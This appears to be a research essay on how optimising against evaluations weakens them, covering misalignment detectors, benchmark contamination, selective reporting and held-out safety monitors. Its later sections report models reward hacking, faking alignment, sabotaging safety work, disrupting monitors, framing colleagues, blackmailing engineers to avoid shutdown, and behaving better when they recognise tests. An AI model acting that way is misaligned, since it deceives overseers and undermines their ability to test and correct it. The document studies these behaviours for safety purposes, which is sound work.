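The same test can give different evidence depending on whether a developer uses it to reject finished models or to train them. Matt MacDermott illustrates this in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (2025). Suppose a developer has many ideas for training an aligned model (one that pursues the goals its developer intended), but only 10% of them work. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Of 1,000 models trained with randomly chosen ideas, 100 would be aligned and 900 misaligned. The test would pass 90 from each group, so half of the models that passed would be aligned.

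Now suppose the developer penalises failure on the test during training. MacDermott assumes that every misaligned model that fails is very similar to a misaligned model that passes in its internal parameters. Training can then remove the signs of misalignment without removing the misalignment. If this happens to every model that would have failed, a pass carries no information and the share of aligned models among those that pass stays at 10%. If training hides the problem in only a tenth of the 810 misaligned models that would have failed, that share still drops from 50% to about 34%.

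The 50% follows from Bayes' rule, given the assumptions, but the 10% is a judgement about where training would lead. MacDermott acknowledges that nobody can be sure how a penalty would change the course of training. Experiments on safety monitors are needed to find out how often training produces concealment.

Filtering also has limits. MacDermott concedes that if only 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the chance of alignment only to about 2%. With the original figures, a model that passed two tests would have a 90% chance of being aligned, but only if the tests made unrelated mistakes. Filtering is also expensive. Only 18% of models pass the original test, so a developer would need five to six complete training runs on average to get a model that passes.

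One commenter on the essay objected that training ideas do not succeed or fail independently. Perhaps alignment is easy and most of them work, or it is hard and almost none do. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all the ideas work and a 90% chance that none do. A model that passes at the first attempt has a 50% chance of being aligned. But a developer who keeps training new models until one passes will always get a passing model, which will be aligned only 10% of the time. Repeated filtering then does no better than training on the test, and the number of failed attempts becomes important evidence.

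Real development also differs from random sampling, as MacDermott acknowledges, because developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next. Another commenter argued that leaving a test out of training is nothing special, since ordinary training objectives already correlate with alignment to some extent. A longer reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, similarly argues that some measures are more useful in training and others are more useful when kept out of it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* also argues that training on a proxy for good behaviour can help produce that behaviour. These objections weaken the case for a blanket rule against training on safety measures. But a developer who trains on a measure still loses evidence from it, because the model can pass either by improving or by hiding its faults.

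### Measuring optimisation pressure

Researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far optimisation has moved a model. For each output of the changed model, they divide its new probability by its original probability and take the natural logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the changed model's outputs, measured in nats. A divergence of one nat means that the changed model's outputs are, on a geometric average, about 2.7 times as likely as they were under the original model.

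One simple way to apply pressure is best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and a scoring system picks the best. Suppose u is an answer's rank, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single random answer is equally likely to have any rank, so its probability density is 1 throughout. The best of n has density nuⁿ⁻¹, which is concentrated near the top. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio gives a shift of

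ln n − (n − 1)/n nats.

For n = 10 this is 2.30 − 0.90, or about 1.4 nats. It rises slowly, to 3.6 nats for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Researchers long treated the formula as exact, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is an upper limit. If a model has only two equally likely answers, choosing the better one shifts the distribution by at most ln 2, about 0.69 nats, however large n is.

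The same limit applies to release candidates if they are independent draws from one development process. Selection also cannot make a rare flaw common. If one candidate in 1,000 has a particular hidden flaw, the top scorer among ten has at most a 1 in 100 chance of having it, even if the flaw always produces the top score. Training has no comparable limit, because each step starts from the model the previous step produced, so the changes accumulate.

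Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a language model is optimised harder against a proxy for human ratings. They used models from the GPT-3 series, which are now far out of date. Human ratings were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the "gold" scores instead. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on its preferences between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell.

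If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score R:

- for best-of-n sampling, R = d(α − βd);
- for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β ln d).

Here α is the initial benefit and β is the damage that grows with pressure. Both depend on the proxy and the method. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. The gain is therefore gone once the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n formula from samples of up to 1,000 answers, then found that it held for up to 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

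Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the answers become unlike those the proxy learned from. Under the simple noise model they analysed, regressional Goodhart makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the problem. The researchers expected no adversarial effects because their models were too weak for such strategies, so the curves may not hold for current models that can recognise tests.

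KL divergence is also a poor way to compare optimization methods. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further than best-of-n sampling did to reach the same proxy score, so a shift of 1.4 nats from choosing among ten candidates does not represent the same optimization pressure as a shift of 1.4 nats from training.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves for methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for true quality. Developers can retrain the reward model on new human feedback as they go, but according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows the decline with diminishing returns.

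How much optimisation a proxy can withstand depends on the data used to train it. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly with √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds about ln M, further optimisation brings little benefit and risks harm. More data helps only slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √ln M by about 40%. The experiments agreed well with the predicted dependence on data, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well in many cases.

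*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that developers of general-purpose AI cannot predict the point where optimisation becomes harmful, and should therefore limit optimisation on principle. Gao and colleagues could predict the peak in their experiment only because they had a gold score with which to fit the curve. A developer has no such score for honesty or safety in general. The nearest substitute is a held-out monitor, which may show quality falling while the gate's score is still rising.

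### Fixing and retesting

A release gate usually runs many times. Engineers test a model, examine its failures, change it and test again, and each round lets some information about the test into development. Even changes that don't improve the model can eventually produce a pass by chance. If engineers make ten versions of the model with a true rate of 88.5%, none of them better than the original, and their test results vary independently, there is about an 82% chance that at least one will reach the 90% pass mark.

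A developer can also exploit chance patterns more efficiently by combining them. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no method could truly predict the label more than 50% of the time. They then selected attributes that seemed to correlate with the label in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the test set because the small chance correlations added up.

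Dwork and colleagues proposed a "reusable holdout" that reveals less about the test data. An algorithm called Thresholdout compares an analyst's result on the training data with the result on the test set. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they agree. If they differ by more than a threshold, the analyst receives the test result with random noise added, which uses up part of a fixed budget. Most checks reveal almost nothing, so analysts can reuse the test set a very large number of times as long as few checks expose overfitting. In the experiment with random data, Thresholdout prevented the classifier from overfitting to the test set.

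Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a simpler method, the Ladder, for machine learning competitions. A participant receives a new score only if it beats their previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise the system shows the old best score again, so small lucky variations give the participant no information. With ordinary scoring, a deliberate attack can create an error that grows with √k, where k is the number of submissions. The Ladder's maximum error grows only with the cube root of ln k. Going from 10 submissions to 1,000 multiplies √k by 10 and the cube root of ln k by about 1.4.

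These guarantees weaken if one developer can submit through many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of test data needed to guarantee a given accuracy with the Ladder grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The same problem could arise inside a company if several teams query a gate separately and share what they learn. Some test sets are already reused heavily. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) recounts that organisers of the ARC Prize, a competition in abstract reasoning, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024.

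The harm from reusing test items varies greatly in practice. Hu and Tang let models propose four new instructions in each round and keep the best if it beat the current one. After many rounds on the same 16 items, the final score on those items was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out items. With 256 items, the gap was only 1 to 5 points. Most proposals after the first round made performance worse, so the loops had many chances to accept a harmful change that happened to score well.

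Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, found much milder effects. They trained 36,000 small image and language classifiers and chose among 30 configurations of settings such as the learning rate, using either the test set or separate validation data. Tuning on the test set inflated scores, but in 20 of 24 main comparisons the average inflation was smaller than the normal variation between runs. The ranking of models hardly changed. On one image benchmark, both approaches chose the same configuration in almost half the runs.

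This difference is understandable because a learning rate affects the whole model and gives little opportunity to exploit individual test items, while a rewritten instruction can change the answers to particular questions. Blum and Hardt suggest that reuse is also often harmless because people who check only whether a new version clearly beats the old one are, in effect, already following the Ladder. In a real competition with 1,785 usable submissions, they found little overfitting and only small differences between the Ladder's rankings and the ordinary ones.

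A release gate for a language model may leak more information about its test than a competition does, because engineers can read the failed conversations as well as the score, and then write training examples that closely resemble them. The Ladder and the reusable holdout limit the information a test returns, so they cannot protect items that engineers have already seen. They also protect only against overfitting to a sample. If the grader scores flattering answers higher, a developer can follow either method perfectly and still select a more flattering model.

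### Which uses of a gate are mild?

A gate remains fairly trustworthy when a developer uses it to accept or reject a finished model, choose among a handful of candidates, or tune a few general settings. With several hundred test items, these uses usually inflate the score by a few points, which the developer can correct with new items. Even these uses become a problem if the decision depends on a difference smaller than the likely error, or if the developer keeps trying until something passes and does not count the failures.

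Fixing and retesting a model can weaken a metric slightly or severely, depending on how engineers make the fix. The metric loses little meaning if they learn only that the model failed and respond with a general improvement. But if they read each failure and train the model on similar examples, it may learn those cases and little else. Engineers can use new test items to check whether the fix extends beyond the original test, but they also need a different grader or careful human review to check whether the model has learned to satisfy the grader.

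Training a model directly on the grader used in the release gate damages the metric most, because the model is under strong pressure to score well and gets direct feedback that rewards it for exploiting the grader's mistakes. This may still be the right way to improve the model, especially if the grader is good and the training is limited. But the developer can no longer treat a high score from that grader as independent evidence of success.

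## What happened to AI benchmarks that became targets?

When companies compete on public benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, scores can rise without a matching gain in ability for three reasons. The first is contamination, where test items or their answers appear in a model's training data. The second is selective reporting, where a developer tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best result. The third is tuning to a test's format, where a developer trains a model for the kind of question or judge a benchmark uses, but not on the test items themselves. There is evidence of all three, but the damage varies widely, and some heavily used benchmarks remain reliable.

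### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

Each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified comes from a software problem that people reported and fixed on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model is given the report and the code from before the fix, and passes if its own fix satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having software engineers screen 1,699 tasks from an older one.

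OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, one of which is that many of the tests were faulty. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the reviewed tasks, the tests required details that the task never mentioned, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

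The other reason was contamination. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the details of each task, including the correct fix, and used it to probe three models for memorized details over 15 turns. A separate judge model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much of the answer. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini reproduced a fix, down to the line numbers, when given only the task's identification number.

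Overly strict tests lower scores, contamination raises them, and the two problems interact. The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark (82 of 500). If a model could pass them only by knowing the original fix, a model without that knowledge could score at most about 84%. The best score had already reached 80.9%, so further gains could increasingly come from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning drew on the software's release notes to identify a parameter that the hidden tests required but the task description did not. The audit makes the top scores hard to interpret, but it does not provide corrected scores because OpenAI did not estimate how many points contamination had added.

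OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A review by AI agents and a researcher found that 27.4% of the tasks were broken, while human engineers put the figure at 34.1%. Even on the lower figure, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score 72.6%, so the leading model must have passed some broken tasks. Some broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. In others, the model may have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement.

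Benchmarks need separate checks for contamination and bad tests, as *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) argues. Even a task too new to be in the training data can have weak tests, and excellent tests don't rule out contamination.

### How much test material do models memorise?

*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that new benchmarks soon spread to code repositories, forums and other datasets, which makes them hard to keep out of training data. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched large collections of web text for benchmark questions. In one collection used to train language models, it found 27.7% of the items in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 32.6% of those in ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. However, a model trained on such text may not have memorised the items.

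*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) provides more direct evidence. The researchers gave four base models a few solved examples and a test question, and let each model keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, none of which were in the input. An item counted as leaked only if the whole question and the reference answer matched. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and in one case copied a spelling mistake. The researchers then recalculated each model's average score over 20 benchmarks with every leaked item marked wrong.

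| Base model | HumanEval items leaked | Original average | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE dropped from first place to last after the correction for leaked items. The correction is probably too harsh, because a model could have solved some of those items without remembering them. ERNIE's HumanEval score fell from 100 to 3.66, which surely understates its ability to write simple programs. But the strict matching rule also misses items that a model remembers only partly or in different wording. The adjusted averages show that contamination differs enough between developers to put a ranking in doubt, but for these reasons they are not estimates of true ability.

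### Fresh copies of old tests

Another way to look for contamination is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8k, a popular set of math word problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Human writers produced 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models.

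Harder problems could also lower scores, so the researchers checked whether the new problems were harder than the old ones. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Two language models that predate GSM8k also did about equally well on both sets.

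The models with the largest drops scored about 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8k, and several model families showed a drop at almost every size. Models more likely to generate the text of GSM8k also tended to drop more, which suggests that memorisation was part of the cause. But the leading models of the time showed little or no drop, and even Phi-2, which lost 6%, solved more than half of the new problems. Zhang and colleagues suspect that stronger models had learned to reason well enough that having seen the test made little difference.

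Later checks have also given mixed results. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) replaced the names and concepts in a logic test, changing "animal" to "angel", for example. Falcon3 10B did significantly worse on the new version, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 showed no meaningful drop. New names prevent a model from repeating a memorised answer, but training on the same type of puzzle could still improve its score.

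Researchers can also compare older and newer test items. *InteractBench* (2026) compared six models' scores, including those of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on programming problems by the problems' year of release, and found no sudden drop on newer problems. Each score averaged all the problems after a given year, which would smooth out a modest change. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) ran a memorisation detector on benchmarks with annual editions. For six models, the median detector score was 5 to 15 points lower on editions released after the model's training data ended. The two findings are compatible because the detector does not measure accuracy, and a model can have memorised old tests and still do nearly as well on new ones.

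A difference in scores between older and newer test items may not come from memorisation, because the newer items may be harder or easier. GSM1k largely avoided this problem.

### Selective reporting on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models by popular vote. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one, and a statistical model converts the votes into scores. A model that leads another by 100 points is expected to beat it about 64% of the time. The Arena might seem hard to game because users keep writing new prompts.

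*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had tested many versions of a model privately and published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which develops competing models. They also simulated how much picking the best version raises a score, but reported the result inconsistently. Their summary gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20.

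"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports a small experiment on the Arena. Two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena disputed the estimate in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and expected the gain to disappear as new votes came in. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that the simulation mixed luck with real differences between versions, and that helping a company find its best version is a proper use of a benchmark.

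The operators are right that luck alone is unlikely to add 100 points. The identical copies had margins of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 10.5 points. With that error, the best of 27 equally good models would score about 21 points too high on average, and more votes would reduce the excess. The gap between the identical copies was also within normal random variation. But even 10 or 20 points can move a model up several places on a crowded leaderboard, so Singh and colleagues' concern about fairness is reasonable.

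LMArena said that any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed, and that it published scores only for publicly available models. The programmer Simon Willison objected that a company could still cherry-pick by using the scores to choose which model to release and leaving the others unpublished. LMArena later promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 votes after release. These votes correct for luck in the earlier score, but they don't measure whether Arena voters want the same things as a product's users.

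### Tuning a model to the test

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the Arena in April 2025, but users were puzzled because it did not seem that good. As 404 Media recounted in *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one it released, so the Arena score was a poor guide to the released model even if the votes were accurate.

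Singh and colleagues tested how much Arena data could help a developer by training three versions of a small model that differed only in the share of Arena conversations in the final training data. They evaluated each version on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena prompts for which a language model judges the responses. The version trained without Arena data beat a rival model 23.5% of the time, compared with 42.7% for the version with 30% Arena data and 49.9% for the version with 70%. Scores on MMLU stayed roughly level, at 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% respectively.

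The researchers see this as a sign of overfitting to the Arena. But MMLU consists of multiple-choice knowledge questions, so training on conversations could improve a chatbot without raising its MMLU score. LMArena also pointed out that ArenaHard does not use human votes. The experiment shows that training on similar prompts can greatly improve a score, but it does not show how much of the gain users would notice.

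Coding agents provide more recent evidence. The MaxxBench benchmark changes the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar programming tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The models may have learned the original tasks too closely, but the changes may also have made the tasks harder. The similar size of the two drops is consistent with either explanation.

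The same researchers found signs that Kimi had seen some hidden tests from another benchmark. While working on nine of 63 tasks, it stated requirements that appeared only in the hidden tests. Its predecessor did so on one. An automated judge identified these cases and may have made mistakes, and a model could guess some requirements without seeing the tests, but format tuning alone does not easily explain the increase.

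### Would maintainers accept the code?

A score can overstate a model's usefulness even without contamination, selective reporting or tuning. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the AI evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review code as they normally would. Maintainers decide which changes go into a project. The four reviewed 296 AI-written changes from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, without being told which changes came from a person and which from an AI.

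They also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. After this adjustment, the models' average acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below their benchmark score, and the reviewers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the automated tests. Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's standards, while others broke other code or failed to fix the reported problem.

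METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their code after getting comments. Better instructions might have prevented many of the style problems, and newer models might do better. METR also found weak evidence that acceptance rates were improving more slowly than benchmark scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when it looked only at the models that had led the field at their release.

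The gap exists because SWE-bench's tests check only part of what maintainers want. A company that used SWE-bench both to approve a coding model and to monitor it could see a stable score while users rejected many of the model's changes. Counting how many changes users accept would reveal the problem, though the company would need a human baseline to interpret the number.

### Test sets that survived heavy reuse

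Research on older machine learning systems gives reasons to be less worried. Researchers had tested their models on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled images, for about a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for both, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new sets was 11 to 14 percentage points lower for ImageNet and 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10.

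Image classifiers scored lower on new versions of the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 tests than on the originals, but their ranking hardly changed. Each point gained on the old ImageNet test went with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new one, and for CIFAR-10 the figure was 1.7. If years of tuning to the test had merely adapted later models to the old images, their advantage over earlier models should have shrunk on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that scores fell because the new images were slightly harder.

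*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) later found that noise in how the two ImageNet sets were matched accounted for much of the drop. Correcting for this left only about 3.6 of the original 11.7 points unexplained. Scores can therefore drop a lot on a new copy of a test even when the models have barely overfitted to the old one.

Competitions on the website Kaggle allow a cleaner comparison because the site usually splits each test set at random into a public part, which provides scores during the contest, and a private part, which decides the winner. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) cited Kaggle as clear evidence that reusing a test set leads to overfitting. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019) examined 120 Kaggle competitions and found little overfitting. Even among the best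 submissions, the effect was typically below one percentage point of accuracy, although some contests had tens of thousands of entries.

The exceptions mostly had very small test sets or splits that were not random. One public test set had only 90 items. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest at least 10,000 items to protect against overfitting. They compared scores rather than ranks because many entries are so close that chance alone can reorder them. Still, they judged that overfitting had not invalidated conclusions about which entries were among the best.

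These results may not carry over to language models, which can be exposed to test data in a different way. Kaggle contestants saw the test questions and their own scores, but not the answers. Image researchers generally used the test set to compare models and choose settings, not for training. A language model trained on web text may have read both the questions and the answers. Fregonara and colleagues found only mild effects from tuning settings on a test set, but when they trained their models directly on the test data as a check, accuracy rose to between 98.9% and 100%.

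Rankings are also more likely to remain valid when all competitors have similar access to the test. Image researchers mostly trained on the same public data, but language model developers use different, often secret, datasets and filter them with varying care. As a result, one model's training data may include most of a benchmark while another's includes almost none of it.

### What benchmarks can show about safety gates

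Public benchmarks have fed into safety decisions. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the company created the benchmark as part of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks. In that framework, the ability to do software engineering unaided was a key part of the "Medium" risk level for autonomy.

When a gate blocks release because a model scores too high on dangerous abilities, inflated scores are the safer error. Contamination makes a model look more capable, and so more dangerous, than it is. Tests that reject correct solutions are a bigger concern because they could hide a dangerous ability. The reverse is true of a gate for honesty or for refusing harmful requests, where a high score favours release and a contaminated test could let an unsafe model through.

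Many safety gates use private test items, which are much less likely to end up in web data. But developers can still choose a model that scored well by luck, or tune a model to the test. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) counts Chatbot Arena as a private evaluation and warns that models may still overfit to the formats and topics popular there. Secrecy also makes outside checks harder, since researchers who have never seen a test cannot write a matched copy or ask a model to recite it.

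The encouraging results from Kaggle apply best to a gate with thousands of randomly chosen items that reports only a total score. Many gates have far fewer items and show engineers more than a total score. Safety gates also rely heavily on graders' judgements, whereas most of the benchmarks here compare answers with a key or run automated tests. The public evidence therefore cannot show how inflated a particular private gate's scores are.

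## Does optimising one safety measure damage the ones held back?

In experiments, training on one safety measure has made some held-out monitors much worse at detecting misbehaviour and others slightly better. A developer that holds a monitor out of training never rewards the model for satisfying it, but training still changes how the model behaves and writes, so a monitor that was accurate before training may be less accurate afterwards.

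Training a model to pass some safety tests damages a held-out test if that test also stops detecting the problem. If the model passes the tests its developer trained it on but fails the held-out one, the held-out test is still useful, because it has detected a problem the others missed.

### Safety training that worked only in chat

Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score through a shortcut its developers did not intend, such as making a coding test pass without solving the problem. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told a model about such shortcuts, either in its prompt or through made-up documents in its training data. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks that Anthropic uses for its real models. The model learned the shortcuts, but it also began to do things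 nobody had rewarded, including cooperating with malicious actors, sabotaging safety work and pretending to share its developer's goals.

MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the model ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts. Afterwards, it behaved well on chat-style tests but stayed misaligned on agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools to carry out a job. A developer that used the chat tests as its release gate would have approved this model. Running the same tests after release would have missed the misalignment again, while a held-out agentic test would have revealed it.

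Anthropic found three remedies that worked: preventing the model from reward hacking, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable, which is called inoculation prompting. With inoculation prompting, the model still learns to reward hack, but it no longer learns to associate it with breaking the rules, and the wider misbehaviour mostly disappears.

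Anthropic had found a similar gap in its own models. In fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether training had encouraged this, and concluded that the main cause was a gap in what the training covered. Nearly all of Claude 4's harmlessness training consisted of chats without tools. Adding tool descriptions to those chats made scores on the agentic tests improve somewhat faster, even though the model never needed the tools.

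Other teams have found the spread from reward hacking to wider misbehaviour less reliable than MacDiarmid and colleagues did. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. The models usually learned to cheat on programming problems, but only some became noticeably misaligned. These are the results for the models that learned about the shortcuts from documents and went on to use them:

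| Model and run | Alignment questions | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 5.5% | 4.0% | 65.0% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 7.5% | 10.0% | 39.0% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 1.5% | 9.0% | 25.0% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 1.5% | 15.0% | 15.0% | 5.7% |

In the first run, one test accounts for about 85% of the total. A developer that asked this model only the alignment questions would have measured its misalignment at 5.5%, even though it framed a colleague in 65% of trials. However, the smaller Olmo model became slightly more misaligned even when the researchers trained it on tasks without the shortcuts, so cheating may not explain all of its score. The two GPT-OSS models, which OpenAI had already put through its own training, did not learn to cheat from documents alone.

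Another team trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b on a wider range of coding tasks with exploitable flaws. Both models learned to cheat often, and GPT-OSS often wrote that it was going to cheat. Yet their scores on the six misalignment tests of MacDiarmid and colleagues stayed near zero. The one exception was that Kimi sometimes disrupted a monitor, as it had before training. The team had not taught the models about reward hacking beforehand, which may explain the difference. Some researchers also mention unpublished attempts that failed, so the published successes may make the effect look more common than it is.

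These weaker results do not undermine the finding about chat and agentic tests, because neither replication repeated the later round of chat-style safety training. Claude 4 also showed the same gap without deliberate exposure to reward hacking. Good behaviour in chat is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour in agentic work, whatever first caused the misbehaviour.

### Training on imitations of a test

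After Claude 4, Anthropic first tried training directly on the kind of test its models had failed. These tests were honeypots, staged situations in which a model has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. Kutasov and colleagues generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios, kept responses in which the model behaved well, and trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on those responses. They also tried training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice, so it isn't tempted to act unethically itself.

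| Training data | Size in tokens (word fragments) | Misbehaviour on honeypot tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Imitation honeypots, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15% |
| Imitation honeypots, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Imitation honeypots, with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

On the honeypot tests, the last two methods look equally good apart from their cost. In an automated audit that covered a much broader range of misbehaviour, the advice data produced the best overall result, while the imitation honeypots did not reduce misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues call training on such imitations risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without greatly reducing it.

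The same thing happened in a released model. Anthropic trained only two production models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on the imitation honeypots. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations unlike those in its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models. Comparing these models by blackmail rate alone would not have revealed the difference.

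In this case the held-back measures still worked, and they showed that the trained one was no longer informative. But the honeypot tests were not fully held back in the advice experiment either. The researchers tried many versions of their training data and judged them partly by honeypot scores, so the dataset they chose may look slightly better than it is.

### Did this training teach Claude Sonnet 4.5 to recognise tests?

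Training on imitations of tests could also make results less reliable on tests that the developer never used in training. If a model learns what alignment tests look like, it may behave well on those tests because it recognises them. The researcher Alexa Pan argued in 2025 that Sonnet 4.5's scores had improved partly because it recognised tests, and that training on test-like data was the likely cause.

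There is good evidence that Sonnet 4.5 recognised many tests. Fortune (2025) reported that it voiced suspicion that it was being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenarios were strange. A later talk, *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, put the figure at 54% to 80% in tests for scheming. Anthropic maintained that the model was safe but called the result an urgent sign that its scenarios needed to be more realistic.

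Recognising tests also affected the model's behaviour. Anthropic's researchers suppressed patterns in its internal activity that appeared to represent a scenario being artificial. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, the model then mentioned tests much less and in some cases misbehaved more. On one set of tests, misbehaviour rose from zero to roughly 8%. The model was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models, so recognising tests seems to explain only some of its improvement.

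The cause is harder to establish. Anthropic found that the model's internal recognition of tests became more prominent during training, and Kutasov and colleagues later confirmed that the model's training included imitation honeypots. Similarly, when OpenAI trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about written rules against scheming, their scheming fell about thirtyfold, but their awareness of their situation increased.

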